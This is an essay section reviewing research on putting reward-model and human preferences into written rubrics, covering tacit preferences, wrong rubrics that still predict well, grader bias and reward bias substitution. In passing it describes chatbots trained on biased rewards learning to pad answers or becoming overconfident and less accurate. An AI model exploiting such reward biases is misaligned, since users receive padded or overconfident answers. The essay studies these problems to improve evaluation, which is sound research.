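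RewardExplainer's results leave a similar gap, because its explainer was trained on test results that GPT-4o didn't have. Adding a few dozen mechanisms that had passed on earlier pairs to GPT-4o's prompt would take little effort and might make its results much closer to the explainer's. A fuller comparison would plant several criteria in a reward model, some obvious and some strange, give both methods the same budget for edits, scores and training, and count how many criteria each one found.

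## How much of a preference can be put into words

Some of what people prefer may not fit into written criteria, which would limit trained explainers and untrained searches alike. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called the knowledge we can't put into words *tacit*. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's preferences written criteria leave out.

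The 42 tasks come from seven fields and use decisions that people had already made, rather than asking anyone to compare texts. One task is to predict which answer the asker accepted on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Others are to predict which stories Reddit readers upvoted or which papers a conference accepted. The target judge is always a person or a group, never a reward model.

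### Three predictors

A program can check some features of a text. For a proposed code change, it can run the software's tests and count those that used to pass but now fail. A grader can judge other features from a written criterion, such as whether the programmer explains what the change does and why. The tacit component of a preference, if there is one, is whatever a model trained on people's decisions can predict that these two kinds of features can't, which might include elegance.

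Spangher and colleagues built a predictor for each level. The first uses only the programs' results, and the second also uses a grader's scores on the written criteria. In both, a trained model combines the results, so nobody has to decide how much each criterion counts. The third is a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the texts and the decisions people made about them. The researchers tried this model with and without the criterion scores and used whichever version did better.

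The bank of criteria draws on 53,413 criteria that an earlier project gathered from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. Spangher and colleagues added more with four automatic discovery methods. In one, a language model reads some texts with their outcomes and proposes criteria that would predict those outcomes, then repeats this with the texts whose outcomes the criteria failed to predict. Another finds features with a sparse autoencoder and then names them, as Movva and colleagues do. Language models turned each criterion into both a program and instructions for the grader, then revised both to measure the stated quality more consistently, without using the human decisions. Spangher and colleagues kept the criteria that best predicted the outcomes. Their main grader, Gemma-4-31B, scores a text on one criterion at a time as 1, 0.5, 0 or "not applicable".

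They measure each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. This is close to agreement, except that the two texts may answer different questions. The comparison between the written criteria (including the programs) and the trained predictor is then

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUC}_{\text{trained}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}}, \qquad \text{share in words} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{trained}} - 0.5}$$

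For the Reddit stories, the written criteria score 0.665 and the trained predictor scores 0.792, a gap of 0.127. The criteria are 0.165 above the chance level of 0.5 and the predictor is 0.292 above it, so the criteria capture 57% of the predictor's improvement over chance.

### Small gaps in mathematics, large ones in fiction

The table gives results for nine of the tasks. A bounty is a prize of reputation points for one answer to a question.

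| Decision | Written criteria | Trained predictor | Share in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, accepted answer | .733 | .764 | 88% |
| Stack Overflow, bounty | .787 | .811 | 92% |
| Mathematics site, accepted answer | .632 | .644 | 92% |
| Mathematics site, bounty | .714 | .738 | 90% |
| Mathematics site, votes | .640 | .688 | 74% |
| Reddit jokes, upvotes | .721 | .760 | 85% |
| Conference papers, acceptance | .668 | .777 | 61% |
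| Conference papers, citations | .724 | .888 | 58% |
| Reddit stories, upvotes | .665 | .792 | 57% |

The gap for stories is well established, with a 95% interval from 0.112 to 0.135. The interval for citations is much wider, from 0.156 to 0.254, because the test covers only 478 papers. For accepted answers on Stack Overflow, the trained predictor's interval runs from 0.736 to 0.791, with its lower end just above the criteria's 0.733. Spangher and colleagues don't rely on gaps below about 0.02, including the one for the mathematics bounty. When they also allowed for features that predict success without reflecting quality, the trained predictor's lead was 0.013 for the mathematics bounty (interval 0.007 to 0.018) and 0.006 for the Stack Overflow one (0.002 to 0.011).

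In most of the tasks in these two fields, written criteria capture nearly everything the trained predictor detects. The paper reports a gap of up to 28% for software, but that figure comes from proposed code changes on GitHub, where the predictor had a non-standard design and could read only the beginning of most changes. Spangher and colleagues mark that result as provisional.

Criteria such as "misdirection/reveal" did well for jokes, even though jokes are often thought hard to explain. In mathematics, programs that checked whether formulas were correct barely predicted which answer the asker accepted, while written criteria about clear and complete reasoning did better.

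Gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in the decision. Spangher and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, meaning a group's shared norms that change too often for anyone to write down. The correlation is moderate (0.46 over 28 tasks), and they acknowledge that the number of people mostly reflects the type of decision, such as a crowd voting or a single person accepting an answer.

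A small gap between written criteria and a trained predictor doesn't mean that individuals can explain their tastes. The predictor can learn only patterns that hold across the data, so differences between people mostly act as noise. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), expert raters largely agreed about checkable faults such as illegible text, but agreed less about visual appeal. If a predictor were trained on their pooled ratings of appeal, written criteria might match it because there was little shared taste to predict, even though each rater could still have strong preferences that are hard to describe.

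### Changing the grader

The criteria's score depends slightly on the grader that applies them. Spangher and colleagues rescored the two bounty tasks with six other language models and refitted the combining model each time. The AUC ranged from 0.700 to 0.723 on mathematics and from 0.748 to 0.779 on Stack Overflow. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also reports small score differences between graders that use a rubric, averaging 0.021 within a model family and 0.039 across families.

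The small spreads understate how much the grader matters, because the programs' results don't depend on it. On mathematics the programs alone reached 0.691. The written criteria raised this by 0.032 with the best grader and by only 0.009 with the worst. On Stack Overflow the gains were 0.041 and 0.010. On both tasks, the gain was about three-quarters smaller with the worst grader. The totals varied more on other tasks, by 0.041 on stories and by 0.073 on jokes. The main grader may have had an advantage on jokes, because it was used in the search for joke criteria.

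Graders agreed much less about individual criteria. For each criterion, Spangher and colleagues compared how the main grader and another grader ranked the same texts. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The median correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.45 on mathematics and from 0.18 to 0.59 on Stack Overflow, depending on the other grader.

The totals can stay similar because many criteria overlap and the combining model adjusts. Suppose one grader's scores for "clear" and another's scores for "rigorous" both happen to predict which answers win. The combining model will rely on "clear" with the first grader and "rigorous" with the second, and predict about equally well. The list of what people seem to value then changes with the grader, even though the same people chose the answers. This is a problem for recovering their preferences, even when prediction is stable. A change of grader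 may also do more harm to a prose rubric, because nobody refits its weights.

### Is the rest tacit?

Spangher and colleagues say they haven't shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. Their case depends on ruling out other explanations, starting with the possibility that the bank lacks some useful criteria.

They estimated the value of the missing criteria with a method for counting unseen species. If biologists keep catching species they haven't seen before, many more probably remain. Let μ be the share of proposals in the last round of discovery that were new, and G the AUC that the search has gained so far. If the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first, the missing ones should add at most

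$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For stories, G is 0.015 and μ is 0.367, so the bound is about 0.009. That would bring the criteria to 0.674, still far below 0.792.

The bound is not very reliable. Spangher and colleagues cut seven searches short at a total of 30 points and checked whether the later gains stayed within it. They state in a footnote that the gains always did, but according to their appendix, the bound held at only 18 of the 30 points. Most failures came early in a search, and the bound held at 13 of the 16 points from the third round onwards. It failed more often when criteria from other published discovery methods were added, with gains exceeding it on ten of 13 tasks. For stories, these criteria raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.703, about four times the gain that the bound allowed.

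Spangher and colleagues then counted these criteria. Together with the bound, this reduced the average share of the preference that could not be put into words on the 13 tasks from 38% to 21%. A gap of 0.080 remained for stories and 0.118 for citations, but none for the BBC's most-read articles. No expert wrote a rubric for any of these fields, so the criteria could probably still improve.

Graders might also apply good criteria badly. Spangher and colleagues tuned the instructions separately for each of several graders. The largest gain in AUC was 0.05, on paper acceptance, where the criteria still scored 0.08 below the trained predictor. Combining all seven graders on the bounty tasks added no more than 0.005. Bad grading is therefore unlikely to explain the larger gaps, unless the graders all misunderstand the criteria in similar ways.

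For citations, the criteria seem to have left out some of what the grader could use to predict the outcome. When Spangher and colleagues had it predict the outcome directly, with no criteria, it reached 0.835, though it may have recognised famous papers from its training. In another test, giving the criteria-based predictor the outcomes of similar papers closed 46% of its gap. How often researchers cite a paper depends partly on what else they are publishing, which a criterion applied to one paper at a time can't capture.

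The trained predictor may also rely on accidental patterns in the data. Stories posted early in a Reddit thread have more time to collect votes, and posting time and order alone predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, higher than the trained predictor's 0.792. When Spangher and colleagues compared only stories posted at similar points in the order, the gap shrank by about 30%.

Spangher and colleagues searched every field for suspect features, such as length, and removed or balanced the ones they found. In a stricter check on 13 tasks, they statistically subtracted the effects of all these features from the trained predictor's scores. The predictor then beat the written criteria on only three tasks: stories, citations and, by just 0.005, one set of public comments on proposed regulations. They reply that the subtraction also removes real quality, since a longer story may be better because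 it has room to develop. They therefore call the other ten results uninformative, which is fair, but the gaps between the predictor and the written criteria on those tasks remain unconfirmed.

Some of the predictor's advantage also depended on being tested on data from the same period as its training data. When it was trained on jokes up to 2018 and tested on later ones, its lead over the criteria fell from 0.060 to 0.007. On conference papers, a similar test reduced the lead only from 0.156 to 0.144.

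The experiment most relevant to whether the preference is tacit used descriptions of stories. The grader described each story in about 60 words, without seeing the votes or the criteria, and Spangher and colleagues trained a new predictor on the descriptions. With almost 77,000 stories, it scored 0.771, compared with 0.665 for the criteria and 0.802 for a predictor trained on the full text. The descriptions therefore kept 77% of the full text's advantage over the criteria. In a smaller run, plot summaries without evaluative language did about as well as the ordinary descriptions.

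Most of what the predictor uses in a story can therefore be put into words. The criteria lacked a rule connecting those words to readers' votes. The trained predictor learned such a rule from thousands of examples, but an explainer has to write it down. Two people who read texts with especially large gaps could name some common qualities, such as a twist or a new idea, but often struggled to define them further. No attempt to turn such observations into criteria closed more than 0.025 of a gap.

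### A ceiling for explainers

Whatever causes the gap, an explainer has to work with the grader it is given. To estimate how well that grader could predict the target judge's verdicts, researchers can have it apply a broad set of criteria and fit a model to combine the resulting scores. A predictor trained directly on the verdicts shows how much more was predictable.

Suppose an explainer's rubric reaches 70% agreement on held-out data, the bank 72% and the trained predictor 82%. The explainer could gain about two points by choosing or combining the known criteria better. The other ten would require new criteria or a better grader, and some may be impossible to gain with any written description. It is unclear whether ARGO's 76% is close to the limit of written descriptions or far below it, because Sodhi and colleagues did not measure agreement for a bank or a trained predictor.

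A longer search may raise this ceiling by finding better criteria, and the trained predictors for the two bounty tasks were still improving when the data ran out. Rubrics written for each request, like Rubric-ARM's, could also do better than a general bank. A grader can exceed the ceiling by using information that isn't in the description, as the one in the citation test seems to have done, but the description doesn't account for the extra agreement.

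Even a perfect description of a person's preferences can't predict careless clicks or influences outside the text. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so researchers don't need a trained predictor to find out how much of its behaviour is predictable. They could start by scoring a bank of criteria to see how much of the shortfall remains without the explainer.

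## How the studies compare, and when a good prediction hides a wrong description

An explainer's description can be false and still reach the highest agreement the grader allows, or true and fall well short of it. Whether researchers can tell these cases apart depends on how they test the description. In the last column of the table, "the truth" means criteria known beforehand to drive the verdicts.

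| Study | Target judge | Form of description | Training signal | Main test | Truth known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodhi and colleagues (ARGO) | Reward model | One rubric per domain | Closeness to the judge's probabilities | Agreement on held-out pairs | No |
| He and colleagues (RewardExplainer) | Reward model | A few reasons per verdict | Rewrites that moved the score as expected | Rewrites of new pairs | No |
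| Xu and colleagues (Rubric-ARM) | Preference labels | One rubric per request | Correct verdicts | Agreement on benchmarks | No |
| Jia, Yang and colleagues (Open Rubric System) | Human labels | One general document | Correct verdicts | Agreement, also with other graders | No |
| Huang and colleagues (CARE) | Human labels | Weighted rubric per reply | Mainly the preferred reply's lead in score | Agreement on held-out pairs | No |
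| Zhu and colleagues | Crowds choosing gambles | Reasoning per problem | Accuracy of predicted percentages | Prediction, swapped reasoning | For artificial rules |
| AlignXplore | Individual users | Profile | Correct predictions | Prediction, also with other graders | Partly: the data describe each user |
| Nam and colleagues (PLUS) | Individual users | Short profile | Probability of the user's choice | Prediction | For simulated users |
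| Wang and colleagues | Reward model | List of biases | None: a search | Rewrites by three editors | For one step of the search |
| Findeis and colleagues | Human labels | Short constitution | None: a search | Agreement, also on reversed labels | For artificial data |
| Spangher and colleagues | People's past decisions | Bank of scored criteria | None for the wording | Comparison with a trained predictor | No |

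Nam and colleagues knew what their simulated users preferred but used this only to measure prediction, which helps less in checking whether a description is right. Zhu and colleagues compared the description's wording with the rule they had planted, as did Findeis and colleagues.

*ARCANE* (2025) also uses a known truth only to score predictions. Its system learns rubrics through dialogue with a stakeholder, and its tests have a known true score for every output. They measure how closely the learned rubric's ranking of eight outputs matches the true ranking, averaged over 44 tasks. This is more demanding than picking a winner, but a rubric with the wrong criteria can still produce the right order. One baseline worth copying is a rubric that the untrained model writes from the task description alone. If a learned rubric ranks outputs no better than that one, we have little reason to think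 it has captured anything about the stakeholder.

### A wrong rubric that wins by five points

Suppose a target judge always picks the longer of two answers. In 90 of 100 pairs, the longer answer is also the more detailed one. In the other ten, the longer answer is padded and the shorter one has more detail.

The explainer writes two rubrics. One tells the grader to prefer detail, which is wrong, but the grader applies it perfectly. The other tells the grader to prefer length, as the judge does, but the grader applies it correctly only 85% of the time, perhaps because it is bad at comparing lengths or because its own training favours substance.

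| | 90 pairs where length and detail coincide | 10 pairs where they part | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefer detail" (wrong) | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| "Prefer length" (right) | 76.5 | 8.5 | 85% |

Training rewards total agreement, so it reinforces the wrong rubric. Testing on 10,000 held-out pairs from the same source would only make the five-point lead more certain.

The grader doesn't have to be perfect with the wrong rubric. Let c be the share of pairs on which the two criteria coincide, a the grader's accuracy in applying the true rubric and b its accuracy in applying the wrong one. The true rubric's agreement is a. The wrong rubric agrees with the judge when the criteria coincide and the grader applies it correctly, or when they part and the grader slips:

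$$\text{agreement of the wrong rubric} = cb + (1-c)(1-b)$$

With c at 0.90 and b at 0.95, this comes to 0.86, still above 0.85. Roughly, a wrong rubric scores higher than the correct one when the two features coincide more often than the grader is right.

On the ten pairs where the criteria disagree, the result is the opposite, 0 against about 8.5, and even three or four such pairs would be strong evidence. They are easy to find here because anyone can count words, but somebody first has to suspect that length might be the real criterion.

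Length and detail are easy to confuse in real studies too. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) ranked twelve chatbots twice, first by a Skywork reward model's scores and then with a grader told to prefer in-depth exploration and detailed analysis. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They concluded that conventional reward models are biased towards longer answers. But their criterion was depth, and a reward model that valued substance and ignored word count could have produced the same correlation.

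In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separated length from correctness by using school mathematics, where an answer can get longer without becoming more correct. They had a language model stretch correct solutions from an average of about 171 words to about 477. Then they checked how often each of five reward models, including the Skywork model from the leaderboard, scored the correct solution above an incorrect one. An older model did better when the correct solution was long, but several of the newer ones did worse, so they were penalising length. Mathematics may differ from everyday questions in this respect, but "prefers longer answers" is not a safe description of current reward models in general.

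### Why more verdicts don't settle it

In the theory of reward learning, this difficulty is called *partial identifiability*. Choices narrow down the reward function behind them but don't fully determine it, because different reward functions can lead to the same choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) summarises this theory, including results by Skalse and colleagues (2023).

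Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a request doesn't change the predicted choices. A chatbot trained on the new scores would also be the same, because training compares each answer only with other answers to the same request.

Changing the scale can do more harm. Doubling every score leaves every winner in place, so a test of plain agreement can't detect it. But the usual training method makes an answer more likely in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is its score and β is a constant that limits how far the chatbot may drift from its starting point. Suppose β is 1 and a chatbot has only two possible answers, which start out equally likely and score 1.8 and 0.6. Training raises the first answer's probability to 77%, or to 92% if the scores are doubled. Two reward models that agree on every winner can therefore produce different chatbots.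 ARGO's training on probabilities has an advantage here, because doubling the scores changes those probabilities.

The most important ambiguity for a description arises when features coincide. If the longer answer in every recorded pair is also more detailed by the same amount, then a reward for length, a reward for detail and any weighted average of the two predict the same probabilities. Lamparth and colleagues note that a feature with no bearing on quality can then be indistinguishable from one that matters, and that a larger sample doesn't reduce the problem.

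Putting the criterion into words also adds ambiguity. A rubric that asks for "thorough" answers could mean long ones or detailed ones, and it leaves the choice to the grader. The rubric might get high agreement because the grader can choose, but a developer couldn't use it to find out whether the judge rewards padding.

### When the labels come from several people

So far the judge has had a single criterion, but human labels usually come from many people. The data may not show who gave each label or what that person cared about. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) call this missing information *hidden context*. A rubric fitted to the pooled labels may not describe the preferences of anyone who gave them.

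Imagine three readers and three answers to one question: a short one, a detailed one and a friendly one.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | Short | Detailed | Friendly |
| Reader 2 | Detailed | Friendly | Short |
| Reader 3 | Friendly | Short | Detailed |

Two of the three readers prefer short to detailed, two prefer detailed to friendly, and two prefer friendly to short. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each reader is perfectly consistent, so no scoring of the three answers can reproduce them. If a random reader labels each pair, the best single ranking matches 5/9 of the labels, or 56%, which is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The remaining labels don't match because the readers disagree with each other, though a researcher might mistake this for careless labelling.

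Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found such circles in the choices of language models. They asked seven models to compare every pair among 50 items, with four wordings and in both orders. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Across nearly all models and tasks, the circles were too large for a single ranking plus random noise to explain, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better. This matters for explainers that learn from a language model's ratings, such as those in UltraFeedback. Fitting existing human choices on the same kind of dilemma took the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings.

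There is little evidence that each ranking in the mixture represents a separate set of values. One model needed the equivalent of almost five rankings to compare the populations of American cities, which is a question of fact. When Chawla and colleagues tested their fitting procedure on artificial data with a known number of rankings, it recovered up to four well but did worse with five. The main evidence for the mixture is that it predicts new choices better, so, like a rubric, it could predict well and still be a wrong description. Chawla and colleagues also mention other possible causes of circular preferences, such as comparing items on several dimensions at once.

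Jia, Song and colleagues looked for hidden disagreement in the reasons for people's choices. They took 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, all on creative or everyday questions, and had GPT-4o propose criteria that would favour each answer. As a group, the criteria behind winning answers could not be distinguished from those behind losing ones. For example, some users preferred long, detailed answers and others short, direct ones. The researchers conclude that people have no unified preference on such questions.

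This claim goes too far, because the test sorted all the criteria into two clusters by overall similarity, which could easily miss a preference that holds 60% of the time. On held-out comparisons from the same data, the best reward model tested picked the winner 68.7% of the time without knowing anything about the user, so people must share some of their tastes. A single rubric could describe those shared tastes, but it would be wrong about many individuals, and its agreement figure wouldn't show which ones.

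### The grader has preferences too

In the length-and-detail example, the grader's 85% accuracy with the true rubric was an assumption. Jia, Song and colleagues measured something close to it with the same criteria. They gave a grader the list written in favour of one answer and asked which answer fit the list better. Sometimes the list favoured the answer the user had picked, and sometimes the other one. A grader that followed only the list would choose the favoured answer equally often in both cases.

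| Accuracy | List favours the user's pick | List favours the other answer | Other answer, with some criteria swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7 | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 95.1 | 83.3 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3 | 85.2 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 86.2 | 78.6 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to follow criteria | 97.0 | 97.5 | 93.5 |

All the untrained graders did worse when the criteria favoured the answer the user didn't choose. In the last column, most of the criteria favour that answer, but a minority favour the user's choice. This is closer to how rubrics work in practice, since most answers do well on some criteria and badly on others. Gemini-2.5-Pro was wrong on more than a third of these mixed pairs.

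This effectively penalises an explainer for naming unusual criteria. If a reward model favours something that most people dislike, a rubric that names it will get less agreement than it should, because the grader doesn't fully apply it. Training will then push the explainer towards more conventional criteria, even though the unusual ones are often what the researchers wanted to find.

Part of the gap may have arisen because GPT-4o wrote weaker criteria for the answers that users rejected, which may have had fewer merits. The last row counts against this explanation, because a small model closed the gap completely after training on lists of such criteria. But GPT-4o had written those criteria in the same way, so some of the small model's success may come from having learned GPT-4o's phrasing.

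The training method is still promising for explainers. The small model learned from criteria that favoured opposite answers, so always choosing the popular one didn't help it. Rubric-ARM's grader lacked this protection and could have learned the labellers' tastes. Researchers could train a grader on opposing criteria, freeze it, and then use it to train an explainer.

A grader's reliability also depends on how its instructions are worded. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve language models with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The annotators judged each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, which gives 35 combinations of language and quality. The researchers tried three versions of the graders' instructions, and the same grader came first with all three in only four of the 35 combinations. Some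 of this variation is probably chance, since the French and Spanish sets have only about 100 pairs each. But a developer who picks the best grader with one prompt and then adds a long rubric changes the prompt far more than these researchers did, so that grader may no longer be the best.

Optimising text against a judge's score can raise that score without raising human ratings, and it can make the text unreadable. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* that the fluency of their optimised text varied widely.

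### What each test can rule out

Agreement on held-out pairs is the least informative test in the table, because a wrong criterion easily passes if it picks the same winners as the right one.

In RewardExplainer's results, prediction and rewriting favored different methods. On the Skywork reward model, He and colleagues compared their explainer, before training it on test results, with the broad attributes produced by an older method, Contrastive Explanations. A grader picked the higher-scored answer 72.1% of the time when it read the attributes and 60.8% of the time when it read the explainer's reasons. Yet only 23.1% of the attributes passed both rewriting tests, compared with 27.1% of the reasons. Part of the reversal occurred because broad attributes are hard to edit into an answer, but prediction was still a poor guide to the rewriting results.

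Giving the description to a different grader is somewhat better, because it rules out private meanings. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the test. In PRIMEAPE, the five best graders agreed with one another more than with people, averaging 0.46 and 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one of the five was wrong about a comparison, another was also wrong 69% of the time. Choosing a grader from another developer hardly helps, since models from different families agreed about as much as models from the same family.

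These figures may overstate the problem for explainers. In most of the cases where all five graders were wrong, the annotators had declared a tie, and preference datasets often leave ties out. Still, if a rubric were "prefer detail" and every available grader took that as a reason to pick the longer answer, the rubric would transfer perfectly between graders, but the researchers would not know whether the judge rewards detail or length.

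Pairs on which two criteria disagree are the first real test of recovery. This test also works fairly well with a biased grader. In the length-and-detail example, a grader's own preference for substance would cause the most errors on those ten pairs. If its accuracy on them fell to 83%, as Gemini-2.5-Pro's did with unpopular criteria, the grader would still get about eight of the ten right using the true rubric and no more than two using the wrong one. With a long rubric of mixed criteria, the margin would be much smaller.

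The weakness of this test is that it compares only explanations somebody has proposed. Natural pairs of this kind can also be odd in other ways. For example, a long answer that says little may be repetitive or evasive, and the judge's verdict might depend on that.

Rewriting answers creates the missing pairs. This method comes closest to showing that a feature causes the verdict, if the edit changes nothing else. But it requires a judge who will give new verdicts. The people who judged an old dataset are usually no longer available, and hiring new people would test their criteria rather than those of the original judges.

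Planted criteria are the strongest test of a method because researchers can count what the explainer found, missed and made up only when they know the true criteria. But success with planted criteria doesn't show that the method describes a real reward model correctly, since the real criteria may be subtler or harder to separate. Rewriting answers tests the description itself. A convincing study would therefore use both, first planting criteria to learn what the method tends to miss and then rewriting answers to check each line of the finished rubric.

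The length-and-detail example would make a good planted test. Researchers could use a simple word count as the target judge, collect pairs in which the longer answer is also the more detailed one 90% of the time, and train an explainer on the verdicts. They could then vary that percentage to find where the explainer starts to name length. This test needs no human labels or reward model. The planted tests in the table included no deliberate decoy like this, so they provide little evidence about the most likely way for a description to go wrong.

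### Acting on a recovered criterion

Sodhi and colleagues hope that developers will use rubrics to decide whether to collect new data, retrain the reward model or add another training signal. A wrong rubric can mislead them. If the judge rewards length but the rubric lists detail instead, the developer will probably see no problem, and the chatbot will learn to pad its answers.

A correct rubric doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Lamparth and colleagues tried the obvious remedy for a length bias, which is to subtract points for length. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on a Skywork reward model with the reward

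$$\tilde{R} = R - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where R is the reward model's score, n is the length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and λ sets the size of the penalty. They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence also became less reliable for predicting whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the damage.

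In *reward bias substitution*, a developer removes the reward for one feature, such as length, and training pushes the chatbot towards another, such as confidence. This can happen because the features are correlated. Cautious phrases are easy to cut because they add words, and reward models tend to score answers lower for including them. Fein and colleagues found that when a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, reward models' accuracy in choosing it over an incorrect one dropped by 22.6% on average.

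Confidence rose only slightly, though, while accuracy fell a lot. Shorter answers may also have left the chatbot less room to work out the facts, which would explain part of the drop in accuracy. Either way, the developer would have removed the known bias and made the chatbot worse. The experiment covers only one small chatbot and one reward model.

Ordinary tests of the reward model wouldn't have revealed this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because the outcome also depends on the chatbot being trained. For example, one chatbot's shorter answers might also be more assertive, while another's might be just as cautious as its long ones. Training with the same corrected reward model could make the first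 chatbot overconfident and leave the second unharmed, but the reward model's score on the fixed test set would be the same.

In the RewardExplainer study, He and colleagues measured their repaired reward models on fixed benchmarks, so the improvements don't show how a chatbot trained on those models would behave. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward-model biases, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting. Their re-tests included the correction from *One Bias After Another*, which shares authors with their paper. It improved results with four of five reward models and worsened them with the fifth.

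They recommend taking two or more different chatbots and using the corrected reward model to train each one briefly, or at least to select the best of several answers from each. Developers should then measure correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. An explainer's rubric could add other features that the reward model may favour to that list. But if the rubric says "detail" when the judge rewards length, the developer will track the wrong feature.
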